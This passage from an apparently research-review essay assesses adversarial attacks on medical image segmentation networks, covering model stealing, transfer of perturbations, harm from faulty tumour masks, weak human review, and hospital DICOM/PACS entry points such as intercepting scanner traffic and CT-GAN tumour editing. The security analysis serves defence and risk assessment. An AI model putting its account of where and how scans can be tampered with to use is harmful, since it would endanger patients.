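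The amount of information in each response helps explain why so few queries were needed. A classifier returns one label per image, while a segmentation model labels every voxel. A volume of 128 voxels on each side returns about 2.1 million labels, although neighbouring voxels mostly repeat the same information. Even an attacker who picked the 200 volumes at random and used no special method obtained a copy with a Dice of 0.82 in both cases. Segmentation models may therefore be easier to copy than classifiers, at least for a common task with plenty of public scans.

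### How close is a stolen copy?

A copy can give the same answers as the target and still have a very different gradient. For example, RadFormer is right on 90% of the test images, so any other classifier that is also right on 90% must agree with it on at least 80%. The stolen copies agreed with RadFormer on at most 80%, so their agreement is no evidence that they are closer to it than an independently trained model of the same accuracy would be.

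Raj and colleagues didn't compute perturbations on their copies, but Li, Yang and colleagues did. They used three steps of SegPGD and expressed the damage to the target as a share of what the same attack achieved with the target's own weights:

share = (clean Dice − Dice under the copy's attack) / (clean Dice − Dice under the white-box attack)

In the test with 200 queries and no shared training data, the share was 37% for UNETR and 12% for MedNeXt. Suppose the target's clean Dice is 0.85 and a white-box attack lowers it to 0.45. Perturbations from the copy would then lower Dice only to about 0.70 for a UNETR and 0.80 for a MedNeXt. An attacker who doesn't know the architecture may therefore get a very accurate copy that is of little use for attacks.

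Making the copy more accurate didn't always help the attacker. In one comparison, pre-training raised the copy's Dice from 0.82 to 0.83 but lowered the share of white-box damage from 32% to 27%. Another version, also with a Dice of 0.83, reached 35%. To make it, Li, Yang and colleagues trained a second model on adversarial examples and periodically averaged its weights into the copy. This also made the copy harder to attack, and may have made it a better match for the two targets, since both had gone through adversarial training.

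All of these attacks were untargeted, and there is good reason to doubt that such copies could force a chosen mask. The surrogate in the heart-symbol experiment had the target's exact architecture and most of its training images, and it still failed to draw the symbol. A copy trained on a few hundred answers usually starts with less, although it has the advantage of learning from the target's own masks, including their mistakes. To find out whether this is enough, researchers would have to draw a chosen mask on the copy and measure how much of it appears on the target.

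An attacker who knows that a company started from MedSAM could also combine the two routes by starting their copy from MedSAM and training it on the answers of the company's model. This would probably be the best surrogate available without the weights, because it would share both its starting point and its labels with the target. Shared pre-training greatly improved transfer between the eye classifiers. The stealing experiments did not test such a copy, so whether it could force a mask is unknown.

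### Withholding the design

Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues recommend supplementing other defences by withholding design specifications and not relying only on standard components. They reason that if a model's training data are entirely public, an attacker can train a surrogate on exactly the same images, and that using private data prevents this.

Their transfer measurements support the part about components, and so does UMI-GRAT, since the attack depends on the target's descent from a public model.

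The case for keeping the design secret is weaker. Secrecy helps only if the attacker guesses the design wrong, and there are not many popular segmentation networks. An attacker can also compute one perturbation that works on several of them. VAFA, the compression attack, damaged abdominal CT masks across architectures without any attempt to match the target. Keeping a common design secret may therefore give less protection than using an unusual design that is public.

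In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy obtains everything except the key, a rule now called Kerckhoffs's principle. Secret designs tend to leak through manuals, patents and former employees, and secrecy prevents outsiders from looking for weaknesses. By this principle, a developer should assume that attackers know the model's architecture and the source of its training data.

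The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a system should still be safe if its design becomes known, but the developer doesn't have to publish it. A company can keep its design private to make attacks harder and still test the model against an attacker who knows the design.

### Weights as a key

A defender of premise 4 could reply that the weights are the key. Even if the architecture is public, nobody can work out the weights from it, because training starts from random numbers. The heart-symbol experiment fits this reply well, since the targeted attack failed only when the attacker lacked the weights.

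Model weights differ from a cryptographic key in several ways. A key with a single wrong bit produces gibberish, but weights that only roughly match the target model's can still be useful to an attacker. Many such approximations partly work for untargeted attacks, and the surrogate in the same experiment did serious untargeted damage.

Kerckhoffs also required that users be able to change the key at will. A hospital that suspects a stolen password can replace it within minutes, but if a model's weights leak, the developer has to train a new model, check its accuracy on patients, perhaps obtain a regulator's approval again and install it at every site. Until then, hospitals must either keep using the exposed model or go back to outlining by hand. Retraining might well stop targeted attacks that depend on the leaked weights, but the old weights would remain a good surrogate for untargeted ones.

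Developers usually give every hospital the same model weights, so one leak exposes them all. They could train a separate model for each hospital, but they would then have to validate and maintain hundreds of models, and two hospitals might get different masks from the same scan.

Finally, every mask a model outputs reveals some information about the model, whereas a good cipher reveals practically nothing about its key in normal use. Li, Yang and colleagues made an accurate copy of a model from 200 outputs. If the developer fine-tuned a public model and froze most of its layers, most of the weights were public before the product existed.

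The weights are still worth protecting, because an attacker who has them can reliably control the mask, while most attacks made without them only damage it. But secrecy protects against the worst attacks, not all of them, and a safety assessment should include the possibility that it fails.

### The value of open models

Keeping models closed harms patient care as well as research. Tian and colleagues reached a Dice score of 0.94 on skin lesions with only 2% of the training data, because MedSAM had already learned much of what the task requires. They also cite a finding that MedSAM cut the time spent outlining structures by at least 82%. A small hospital or a group that studies a rare disease may not have enough labelled scans to train a good model from scratch.

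Security research depends on open models too. Xia and colleagues needed access to SAM to discover the weakness in models derived from it. Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues advise developers of clinical systems to withhold design details, but published the code and all the trained models from their experiments. Their advice is consistent with this because nobody treats patients with those models, and other researchers need them to check the results.

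Developers could reasonably publish research models and keep the weights of deployed products private. A product fine-tuned from a public model would still be at risk, because the public model stays available. Developers can reduce this risk by fine-tuning more of the network, or by including perturbations computed on the public model in adversarial training. Neither is a proven remedy, and Xia and colleagues offer no tested defence.

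Developers can measure the risk before they release a product by running UMI-GRAT on the public model, feeding the altered scans to the private model built from it, and seeing how far the Dice score falls. They can do the same with an attack that hides a tumour or enlarges an organ. If the private model fails these tests, keeping its weights secret will not protect it from anyone who can download the public model.

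## Harm from a wrong segmentation

A wrong mask harms a patient only if somebody acts on it. Two premises of the argument for limited risk depend on what happens when someone does: premise 1, that a useful manipulation requires a mask chosen in advance, and premise 5, that the untargeted damage an attacker can do without the model's weights is minor. Most attack studies report only an overlap score, so most evidence on harm has to come from research on ordinary segmentation errors.

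### A scale of attacker goals

Attack goals differ in how much of the mask the attacker must control. The table lists them from least to most demanding.

| Goal | What the mask must show | Whom it could serve |
|---|---|---|
| Any error | Anything except the correct outline | A saboteur who wants staff to lose time or stop trusting the software |
| Lesion missed | No tumour, or much less of it | Someone who wants to harm one patient or hide a disease |
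| Organ larger or smaller | A width or volume beyond some threshold | A fraudster who wants a particular diagnosis |
| Edge moved in one place | A tumour cut short on one side, or a healthy organ out of position | Someone who wants to harm one radiotherapy patient |
| This exact outline | Every pixel as planned | Hardly anyone, apart from researchers testing what is possible |

An attacker doesn't need an exact outline to commit fraud or sabotage, or to harm one patient. Premise 1 is therefore believable only in its looser sense, in which any mask with the desired property counts.

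An attacker who has the model's weights can easily change an organ's size in the segmentation, within limits. Bortsova and colleagues targeted a mask in which the heart was 1.2 times its normal size, and at a noise level of 0.04 the network's output matched that target with a mean IoU of 0.994. At 1.8 times, the IoU was 0.951. The left lung was harder to enlarge, with an IoU of 0.783 at 1.8 times its normal size.

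Hiding a lesion may be the most worrying goal for an attacker without access to the model's weights. If a network has only two labels, tumour and background, the only wrong label for a tumour voxel is background. The attacker can lower the tumour score everywhere, because doing so leaves the rest of the scan labelled as background. They don't have to push neighbouring voxels in opposite directions, which made the heart symbol difficult. An imperfect surrogate might therefore be good enough to hide a tumour, though the transfer experiments mostly report overlap scores, not how many tumours disappeared.

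However, an untargeted attack will not always shrink a lesion's mask. Dietrich and McShannon's average precision and recall imply thyroid nodule masks of about the usual size, although they suggest that their frequency attack mainly made the network draw the nodules too small.

### What Dice and IoU leave out

Suppose a tumour is a sphere 30 mm across and the network draws its radius 10% too short. The edge is off by only 1.5 mm, but volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the mask contains 0.9³ = 0.729 of the tumour and misses 27% of it. The Dice score is

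2 × 0.729 / (1 + 0.729) = 0.84

A doctor comparing this volume with a correct one from an earlier scan would conclude that the tumour had shrunk by more than a quarter.

Other errors have the same Dice score but very different consequences. The network might miss the same 27% in a single piece on one side of the tumour. Or it might outline the whole tumour correctly but also wrongly mark a separate region in another organ, with 37% of the tumour's volume. The table compares the three errors, assuming a radiotherapy planner adds a 5 mm safety margin around the mask.

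| Error | Dice | Measured volume | Tumour outside the margin | Visible sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too small all round | 0.84 | 27% too low | None | Edge 1.5 mm too far in |
| One side missing | 0.84 | 27% too low | About 8% | A flat side, up to 10 mm short |
| Island in another organ | 0.84 | 37% too high | None | A separate ball 22 mm across |

The island could lead to treatment of healthy tissue, but anyone who looked through the slices would notice it. The uniformly small mask looks reasonable, and in radiotherapy the safety margin compensates for the error, but a measurement of the tumour's response based on this mask would be unreliable. The missing side is the most dangerous of the three in radiotherapy, because part of the tumour lies beyond the margin. IoU does not distinguish these errors either, since it is 0.73 for all three.

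Overlap also depends on the size of the structure. If a network draws every edge 1 mm too far in, the segmentation of a spherical tumour 10 mm across has a Dice score of 0.68, while that of a spherical organ 100 mm across has a score of 0.97. A drop of 0.1 in Dice can therefore reflect a much larger movement of the edge in a large structure than in a small one.

Distance measures add some of the missing information, but they can disagree with Dice. Dietrich and McShannon also measured the distance between outlines, ignoring the worst 5% of points. After the speckle attack, denoising raised Dice from 0.47 to 0.57 but also slightly increased this distance, from 47.6 to 49.6 pixels. On clean images, denoising left Dice at 0.76 and increased the distance from 32.9 to 40.8 pixels. Whether denoising helps therefore depends on the measure, and neither measure shows whether a doctor would have treated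 the nodule differently.

Surface Dice, another alternative, measures how much of two outlines lies within a set distance of each other, so only shifts larger than that distance lower the score. Rhee, Cardenas and colleagues found in *Automatic contouring QA method using a deep learning–based autocontouring system* that surface Dice with a tolerance of 1 to 3 mm was the most accurate measure for detecting contouring errors in the female pelvis. Surface Dice would still need a second measure to show whether an error made a tumour too large or too small.

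### Ordinary errors and radiotherapy dose

No study appears to have measured how an adversarial segmentation error affects radiation dose, diagnosis or patients' health. Wang and Xu warn that attacked tumour masks could lead doctors to overlook cancer or destroy healthy tissue, but they measured only Dice. Their networks also outlined the stomach and bowel, although one of their tables labels these structures as tumours. The results below all come from ordinary, unintended errors.

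Many such errors hardly change the dose. In *Nested-block self-attention for robust radiotherapy planning segmentation* (2021), the editing needed for automatic outlines of head and neck organs ranged from 16% for the spinal cord to 49% for the oral cavity. Yet the doses based on the automatic and manual outlines differed by less than 2 gray and less than 2% for every organ analysed.

The position of a segmentation error can matter more than its size. *A Modality-Adaptive Method for Segmenting Brain Tumors and Organs-at-Risk* (2018) describes a network that sometimes drew the eyes too large where their outer wall was thin. This did not affect the dose measure, because that region was always far from the tumour. The automatic outline of the optic chiasm, where the optic nerves cross, gave a maximum dose somewhat above 54 gray, and the researchers considered this disagreement with the manual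 outline clinically relevant.

False islands in a tumour mask are a clearer danger, because planning software aims radiation at them. In *Impact of random outliers in auto-segmented targets on radiotherapy treatment plans*, Poel, Rüfenacht and colleagues (2022) drew artificial islands on the scan of a patient with glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, and recomputed the treatment plan. The islands increased the dose to healthy brain, mainly in the volume that received 5 to 15 gray. Sensitive organs typically received a higher dose when they lay between an island and the real target. The dose to the real target changed little.

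Networks also produce islands without any attacker. Poel and colleagues found 1,887 of them in 120 automatic predictions for 20 patients. After they combined the tumour with the surrounding swelling and added a safety margin, 137 islands remained. These averaged about 1 cm³ in volume and 38.5 mm from the target. For a target of 200 cm³, one such island would lower Dice only to 0.998. A majority vote among five networks reduced the number of islands.

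Most of these dose studies are small, with no more than 20 or 40 patients, according to *Large-scale dose evaluation of deep learning organ contours in head-and-neck radiotherapy*. Their conclusions can also depend on the outcome chosen. *Divergent Clinical Equivalence Findings from DVH and NTCP Metrics* (2024) reports that in head and neck radiotherapy, dose measures and estimated complication probabilities can lead to different conclusions about whether two organ outlines are equivalent.

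Small dose effects from ordinary segmentation errors are weak evidence that adversarial errors would be harmless. Ordinary errors may fall on a different side of the tumour each day and partly cancel out over a course of treatment. An attacker who can alter every scan would try to put the error on the same side each time. Checking the dose may not reveal the error, because a plan made for a wrong outline can meet every dose limit when the software evaluates it against that outline.

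### How much experts disagree

Reviewers have no single correct outline to compare a mask with. In *Clinical validation of AI‐assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning*, Arjmandi, Sebzari and colleagues (2025) asked two oncologists, each with more than 10 years' experience, to outline the treatment target on scans of 15 prostate cancer patients. The oncologists' hand-drawn outlines had a mean Dice of only 0.78 with each other. When each oncologist outlined the same scans again at least two weeks later, the Dice between their new and earlier outlines was 0.86 for one and 0.83 for the other.

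The tumour drawn 10% too small has a Dice of 0.84, which is within this range, so a reviewer could easily mistake it for a colleague's reasonable opinion. The error can still be harmful, because an attacker could make every tumour too small, while honest disagreements can go in either direction.

The oncologists agreed more closely when they edited automatic outlines than when they drew their own. The mean Dice score between them rose from 0.78 to 0.89 for the treatment target and from 0.76 to 0.90 for the rectum. But for these two structures, the edited outlines were generally no closer than the hand-drawn ones to a reference that three experts had agreed on. Arjmandi and colleagues suggest that one possible reason agreement improved without accuracy improving is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's answer.

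The rise in agreement has been seen at more than one hospital. Darby, Kilgour and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-observer variability in radiotherapy contouring with the use of autocontouring software*, reviewed 25 studies and concluded that automatic contouring reduces disagreement between experts, though less so where the anatomy is complex. Some of the studies left only a week or two between drawing by hand and editing, so the experts may have remembered their earlier outlines. The agreement matters for security because two doctors who edit the same faulty mask are not independent checks on it.

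### How often people correct faulty outlines

The most direct evidence comes from a bladder cancer study, *Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy* (Guberina, Khouya and colleagues, 2026), in which 13 physicians received outlines of treatment targets that software had carried over from an earlier scan of the same patient. The researchers had selected parts of the outline where two algorithms differed by more than 5 mm and where nearby landmarks showed the right position. The physicians did not know which algorithm had produced each outline and had up to 100 minutes to correct ten cases.

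On average, physicians left 70% of the error after correction, so an edge that was 10 mm out would still be about 7 mm out. The best physician left 43%, and the worst corrected essentially nothing. Physicians with more than two years of contouring experience left somewhat less of the error than beginners. In 151 of 169 comparisons, the algorithm with the larger initial error still had the larger error after correction.

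Combining all 13 physicians' corrections into a consensus outline hardly helped, since about 62% of the error remained. The physicians had all started from the same wrong outline and moved it too little. Pooling should have removed much of the error if they had made independent mistakes around the correct edge.

The remaining errors also affected the dose. With a 3 mm safety margin, 23% of the areas that the corrected outlines still missed received an effective dose below 95%, compared with 38% before correction. A 7 mm margin reduced this to 8%. The missed areas were small, typically 1.4% of the target, and the study used deliberately difficult cases at one hospital. The results still weaken the case for human correction as a defence, especially as these physicians knew that their task was to adjust the outline.

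Reviewers may miss even an obvious error if they think that checking outlines is somebody else's job. In *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools*, Nealon, Douglas and colleagues (2023) planted errors in cases and told participants that the test was about how easy a planning system was to use. One physicist caught half of the contour errors. After a software fix, three other physicists each reviewed five cases, and all three failed to notice that ten slices had been deleted from the target in one of them. The test was very small, and the physicists said that judging target outlines was a physician's responsibility. Hospital staff could easily have the same misunderstanding without knowing it.

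Group review catches more errors but still misses many. In *A blinded, prospective study of error detection during physician chart rounds*, Talcott, Lincoln and Kelly (2020) inserted treatment plans with simulated errors into weekly review meetings, where doctors detected 55% of the clinically significant problems. The errors were not limited to outlines. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* cites a study of diagnosis in which clinicians abandoned their own correct decision for a computer's wrong advice in 6% of cases.

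Hospitals can watch for growing overreliance on the software. *ESR Essentials*, from the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics, recommends tracking how closely the final masks match the software's and how long radiologists spend adjusting them. If the match improves and the adjustment time falls while the model stays the same, the radiologists may simply be accepting more of its output.

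### Automatic checks

Software can also check outlines for errors and, like people, it finds large errors more easily than small ones. In *Automatic detection of contouring errors using convolutional neural networks*, an automatic check flagged 81% of outlines with major errors and raised false alarms on 1% of the others. When minor errors also counted, it flagged 61% of the faulty outlines and raised false alarms on 20% of the rest. These averages exclude the optic chiasm.

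Rhee and colleagues' method compares the outlines of two independent systems, and it detected errors with an accuracy above 0.9 for most structures in the pelvis. Its ability to detect an attack depends largely on whether the perturbation transfers to the second system. If the systems fail in different ways, their outlines would still differ and trigger an alarm, but if both miss the same tumour, the matching outlines would give false reassurance.

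In *Gross failure rates and failure modes for a commercial AI‐based auto‐segmentation algorithm*, Temple and Rowbottom found extremely low rates of gross failure for head and neck organs, and suggest that hospitals with sufficiently accurate automatic checks may soon be able to stop inspecting every outline. That may be reasonable for ordinary errors, but a low failure rate on unaltered scans doesn't predict how often the software would fail on scans altered to make it fail.

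### Whether the noise is visible

A doctor who misses the error in a mask might still notice the noise in the scan. In Budathoki and Dhakal's examples, the noise becomes easier to see as its level rises, but visibility also depends on how the doctor displays the image.

CT brightness is measured in Hounsfield units, and viewers show only a chosen range of them, called the window, spread from black to white. If a network's input covers 2,000 units, an attack at a noise level of 8/255 can change each pixel by at most about 63 units. The prostate scans in Arjmandi and colleagues' study initially had window widths between 250 and 1,130 units. A 63-unit change is 6% of the range from black to white in the widest of these windows, where it could pass as faint grain, and 25% in the narrowest, where it could make the scan look badly degraded.

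An attacker may also be unable to confine the noise to one small region. When Bortsova and colleagues restricted it to a box around the heart, they could no longer get the network to output the heart symbol properly, because the network also uses the surrounding pixels.

The attack can leave clues in the mask as well. When Bortsova and colleagues tried to shrink a clavicle, the lung outline usually closed in around it, although their target mask left a gap there. A careful reader might find that odd. These clues don't help if the attacker alters only the copy of the scan that goes to the network, because the doctor then sees a clean image.

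### When human review is enough

Premise 5 is most convincing when a qualified person examines every slice, sees that the mask is plainly wrong and has time to redraw it. The main loss is then the time the software would have saved. Darby and colleagues cite savings of 30% to 40% in contouring time, or about 18 to 24 minutes on an outline that takes an hour by hand. An attack that ruined the mask would cancel that saving and add the time spent discovering the problem. That is tolerable for one patient, but it could delay treatment if it happened to every patient at once.

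Moderate errors in a mask can be more dangerous than severe ones because reviewers are more likely to miss them. Suppose, hypothetically, that an untargeted attack alters 1,000 scans, making 700 masks obviously wrong and 300 wrong but plausible. If reviewers catch 95% of the obvious errors and half of the plausible ones, 35 obviously wrong masks and 150 plausible ones still reach the next stage of care. The average Dice score across all 1,000 scans would provide little information about those 150 patients.

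Review is also a weak safeguard when doctors start from the faulty mask and edit it, as the bladder study shows. A safer check would have a second person outline the important edges without seeing the software's mask, even if only for a sample of patients. This takes time, which is scarce in online adaptive radiotherapy, where staff redraw the target during the treatment session. A checklist could at least make clear who is responsible for the outline, and *Development and validation of a checklist* cites several studies in which checklists improved error detection.

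Premise 5 fails completely if nobody looks at the mask. A system that writes a cardiothoracic ratio or a tumour volume directly into a report gives the doctor a number that may look normal. An untargeted attack that changes this number by a few per cent could move some patients across a diagnostic threshold without the attacker choosing which ones.

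## Access, motive and the likelihood of an attack

An attacker whose perturbation works on their own computer must still get it into a real scan before the segmentation software reads the scan. The perturbation must also survive any resizing or compression on the way and go unnoticed by everyone who handles the scan. An attacker who can do this has considerable access to the hospital's images, and could use that access in ways that require no knowledge of the model.

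### From the scanner to the clinician

In a typical hospital, a technician runs the scanner from a PC, which sends each finished scan to the picture archiving and communication system (PACS), a central server that stores scans and supplies them to radiologists' workstations. These systems exchange scans using DICOM, the standard file format and network protocol for medical images. Segmentation software typically gets a copy of the scan from the PACS and sends back the mask as a separate file.

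*CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019) maps the points at which an intruder could tamper with a scan. The table includes those points and adds image capture, the segmentation software and the stored mask.

| Where the change happens | Who could make it | Who receives the altered file |
|---|---|---|
| In front of the scanner or camera | Whoever takes the image | The software and the doctor |
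| The scanner's PC | Technicians, service engineers, malware | The software and the doctor |
| The cable from scanner to archive | Anyone who can attach a small device | The software and the doctor |
| The archive | Administrators, intruders with a password | The software, the doctor and later readers |
| The link from archive to segmentation software | Hospital IT staff, the software's supplier | Only the software |
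| The stored mask | Anyone who can write to the archive | Only the doctor, who sees a false mask on a genuine scan |
| The radiologist's workstation | Malware in the viewing program | Only the doctor |

An attacker has to add adversarial noise at one of the first five points, because the network has already produced its mask by the sixth. The link to the segmentation software suits the attacker best, since the doctor still sees a clean scan.

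In a test that a hospital had agreed to, Mirsky and colleagues waited at night until the cleaning staff opened the doors, then connected a Raspberry Pi, a credit-card-sized computer, between the CT scanner's PC and the network. Installing it took 30 seconds, and they could control it by Wi-Fi from a waiting room about 20 metres away. When they scanned a medical dummy, the device intercepted the images, which crossed the network in readable form. Within 10 minutes, they had also collected the usernames and passwords of more than 27 staff members.

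### Resizing, compression and time

Segmentation software rarely uses a scan unmodified. Dietrich and McShannon shrank their ultrasound frames from 802 by 1,054 pixels to 256 by 256 before giving them to the network, and they computed their attacks on the smaller frames. An attacker at the scanner would have to alter the full-size frames, in which about 13 pixels correspond to one pixel of the network's input. They could enlarge the perturbation to fit, but they would need to know or guess the input size and the resizing method, and a wrong guess would blur the pattern.

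Blurring doesn't necessarily defeat an attack. In the same study, resizing and blurring the images undid only part of the speckle attack's damage. But that attack uses smoothed noise, and these steps might work better against a perturbation tuned pixel by pixel.

Rounding is a smaller obstacle on CT. A noise level of 8/255 can allow changes of dozens of Hounsfield units, so rounding each pixel to a whole unit removes almost none of the perturbation. Compression may not matter much either, since Mirsky and colleagues write that medical scans are usually uncompressed. If a hospital does use lossy compression, the attacker would have to test whether the perturbation survives it.

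The attacker may also have little time. A radiologist sometimes reads a scan immediately, and some archives have no direct internet connection, so Mirsky and colleagues expect an attacker to install malware that alters scans on site without further instructions. Malware that carries a copy of the model or a surrogate could compute a perturbation locally. An attack that needs hundreds of queries for each scan would be harder to complete in time.

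### Exposed servers and unsigned scans

A remote attacker needs a server they can reach over the internet, and there are thousands of these. Trend Micro's *A Hidden Vulnerability in Healthcare* explains that DICOM dates from a time when hospital networks were isolated, so the protocol was designed for trusted networks. DICOM has security features, but many hospitals don't use them.

Researchers who scanned the whole internet found 2,774 unprotected DICOM addresses in 2014 and 2,782 in 2016, according to AuntMinnie's *Unprotected DICOM servers remain a security risk*. HIPAA Journal reports that Trend Micro later counted 3,627 reachable DICOM servers in more than 100 countries, including 1,189 in the United States. Most recently, the security company Forescout found more than 5,500 medical information systems exposed online, according to Help Net Security's *Medical devices patients rely on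 most are least prepared for quantum attacks* (2026). About 40% of these, or roughly 2,200, were PACS. The methods differ too much to show a trend, but the problem has lasted for more than a decade.

Counts of exposed records and systems are better evidence of privacy risk than of tampering risk. *Millions of Patient Records at Risk* (Yazdanmehr, 2023) found 43.5 million exposed health records, with details such as examination results and the referring doctor. An intruder who can read such records can't necessarily change them. Rapid7's *Your MRI is Online* (2026) found more than 30 British systems that answered DICOM requests from the internet, but checked only that they responded. Even an intruder with permission to change files may find mostly old scans that the software has already segmented.

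Some intruders have reached the archive. Asia Today's *Military System With 1.15 Million People's Medical Data Breached* (2026, in Korean) describes unauthorised access to the PACS of six South Korean military hospitals in late 2025, through a port that stayed open for months. The system held images of about 1.15 million people. Investigators estimated the traffic at 8 gigabytes, or about 1,000 X-rays, but had not confirmed that any data leaked. Software flaws can also let intruders in. Yesil Science's *FDA Recalls IntelePACS Software Over Cyber Risk* (2026) reports the recall of a widely used imaging archive because of a critical security flaw.

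Once inside, an intruder may find the scans poorly protected. The supplier of the PACS that Mirsky and colleagues tested, which had more than 2,000 installations, told them that its hospitals did not encrypt this traffic because doing so was not common practice. DICOM also lets a scanner attach a digital signature to each scan, so that software can later detect any change, but Mirsky and colleagues had never seen a PACS use one. Some hospitals may have improved their security since 2019. According to Healthcare in Europe's *Radiology vs. ransomware* (2026), the American College of Radiology and the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine have new cybersecurity guidelines for imaging departments.

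### Who would gain from it

The best-known argument for taking the threat seriously is financial. In *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019) point out that American insurers process billions of claims a year, increasingly with automated checks, and that doctors and insurers have opposing interests in the result. They put medical fraud at $250 billion. Much of it consists of small distortions, such as billing for a slightly more expensive service than the one provided.

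In one hypothetical case, an insurer pays for the removal of a mole only if a classifier labels the mole in a photograph as suspicious. A dishonest dermatologist might first submit photographs of other patients' moles. If the insurer then starts checking that each photograph belongs to the right patient, the dermatologist could add adversarial noise to a genuine one. This attacker does not need to break into a computer system, because taking and submitting the photograph is part of the job.

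Other insiders could have the opposite motive. *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Chung and colleagues, 2018) suggests that an insurer could add noise to photographs of mild diabetic eye disease so that fewer patients qualify for surgery. It also describes an eye doctor who fixes a patterned patch to the camera lens, which alters every image before any computer records it. In the paper's tests, digitally added patches lowered an eye classifier's accuracy from 91% to 0.3% when the attacker had the classifier's weights, and to 3.9% when the attacker used a surrogate model. Such a patch is easy to see, so the attack works only if nobody looks at the photographs.

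Hospitals also change their systems slowly. In 2013, most American hospitals still used a 1978 edition of the international disease codes, although its replacement had come out in 1990. Finlayson, Chung and colleagues conclude that a weakness in medical software could persist for years after its discovery.

Most of these examples involve classifiers. The drug trial is the most relevant to segmentation, because researchers often judge a cancer drug partly by whether tumours shrink. If a regulator accepted automatic measurements, a company could add noise to the scans taken after treatment so that the software outlines the tumours too tightly. Moving the edge of a spherical tumour 30 mm across inwards by 0.5 mm reduces its measured volume by about 10%.

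A small bias like this might go unnoticed in one patient and still shift the average for a whole trial. The company wouldn't need a chosen mask for any particular patient, and it could tolerate many failures. This makes the trial a more promising target than most for an attacker without the weights. But the attacker would need perturbations that push outlines inwards more often than outwards, and the existing transfer experiments don't establish that a surrogate model can produce them.

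### Adding or removing a tumour

An attacker who can alter a scan can add or remove signs of disease. Mirsky and colleagues did this to lung CT scans with two generative networks, which learn to produce realistic images. One adds cancerous nodules and the other removes them. Their program cuts a small cube out of the scan, blanks its centre and has a network fill the gap to match the surrounding tissue. It then adds noise to hide any blurring and pastes the cube back.

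Training each of the two networks on a public collection of 888 scans took 26 hours on one graphics card. The attack uses no information about any segmentation or diagnostic model, and it fools doctors as well as software.

To test this, Mirsky and colleagues asked three radiologists with two, five and seven years' experience to read 80 scans, and didn't tell them that some were fake. The team had added cancer to 30 scans and removed it from another 30. Of the remaining 20, ten showed real cancer and ten were clean. The table combines all three radiologists' readings.

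| Scans | Readings that found cancer |
|---|---|
| Cancer added | 89 of 90 |
| Cancer removed | 9 of 90 |
| Real cancer, unaltered | 29 of 30 |
| No cancer, unaltered | 0 of 30 |

By these counts, removal succeeded in 90% of readings. The paper's summaries give higher figures, 94% in the introduction and 95.8% in the results section. A prize-winning lung cancer detection model did no better than the radiologists. It found cancer in all 30 scans with nodules added and missed it in 26 of the 30 scans with nodules removed.

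The radiologists then read 20 more scans after learning about the attack. According to the results section, adding tumours still succeeded 70% of the time and removing tumours 90%, but the introduction gives 60% and 87%. These figures are rough because there were only five scans of each kind. They suggest that a warning helps more against added tumours than against removed ones, which leave a doctor nothing suspicious to examine.

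Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues think attackers are more likely to use noise than realistic editing, because such editing is difficult and needs a lot of training data, while faint noise leaves the scan looking real. A test by Mirsky and colleagues gives this some support. When they pasted ready-made tumours into scans, a radiologist identified all ten fakes, but also called three genuine scans fake. However, their better method worked with 169 examples of large nodules, expanded by flipping, shifting and rotating them, and they published their code. The difficulty of editing is therefore not much of an obstacle, at least for lung nodules. Noise attacks are also difficult, because the attacker needs the target model's weights, a good surrogate model or the ability to query the target.

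### Changing the mask directly

If the goal is a false mask, the simplest method is to edit the mask file. Someone who can write to the archive could wait for the software to finish and then replace its mask with any outline, including a heart symbol. The attacker needs neither gradients nor knowledge of the network. Widening the heart's outline by ten pixels might be difficult with transferred noise, but this method requires only ordinary image editing.

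*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) argues that research on small perturbations often describes attackers who use harder methods than they need. In a common example, someone puts subtle marks on a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it. Knocking the sign over is easier and requires no machine learning. A criminal also gains little from a cheque that only a machine misreads, because a bank employee who checks the image will reverse the payment.

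Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by what they can submit. Some can submit anything, some need an input that doesn't look suspicious, some must preserve certain content, and some can make only changes that nobody could distinguish from the original. They looked for a real system whose attackers fall into the last group and found no compelling example.

An attacker may not need to change an image at all. Every model makes some mistakes, and an attacker with many images can submit the ones the model already gets wrong. For example, a dishonest clinic with thousands of patients could submit scans on which the software overestimates tumour size. Making the model more robust to noise would not prevent this, and could make the problem worse if the model became less accurate on unaltered scans.

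The objection that an attacker has easier options is strongest for outsiders who break into a hospital's archive. They can edit the scan or the mask directly, or lock the whole archive for ransom. The objection is weaker for attackers like the dermatologist and the drug company, because they have to submit a genuine scan to someone else's software and can't reach the stored mask.

### Noise as evidence of fraud

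Gilmer and colleagues concede that a less noticeable change can give an attacker better deniability or let an attack continue for longer. Finlayson, Chung and colleagues had already made a stronger version of this point for medicine. X-rays and photographs of the retina can identify a patient almost as well as fingerprints, so an insurer can catch a doctor who submits another patient's image, but adding noise to the right patient's image leaves the identifying features in place.

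Adversarial noise is also hard to detect in borderline cases. If specialists disagree about whether a mole is dangerous, a reviewer of the altered photograph may accept the model's answer as reasonable. The same could happen with a tumour outline, since experienced oncologists often outline the same tumour differently. An invented tumour is riskier for the attacker, because a biopsy or a second scan may show that it never existed.

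Investigators would also have more trouble tracing noise than a replaced mask. If someone swaps the mask file, the hospital can rerun the software and get a different outline, but if the noise is in the stored scan, the software will repeat the same mistake, and the mistake will look like an ordinary fault in the model.

Adversarial noise is hard to notice, but that no longer protects a fraudster once investigators find it. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues write that a calculated perturbation has almost no chance of arising by accident, and they call adding one overt fraud. Rotating a photograph to an angle that the model misreads is much easier to explain, because a dermatologist can hold the camera at any angle. A careful fraudster might therefore prefer the rotation.

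Adversarial noise makes most sense for an attacker who handles genuine scans, expects somebody to inspect them later and needs to influence an automatic decision that no doctor will check. Few people outside insurance and drug trials seem to be in that position. Even there, the scenarios from 2018 and 2019 assume that insurers or regulators rely more heavily on automatic image analysis than they did at the time.

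### How regulators rate the risk

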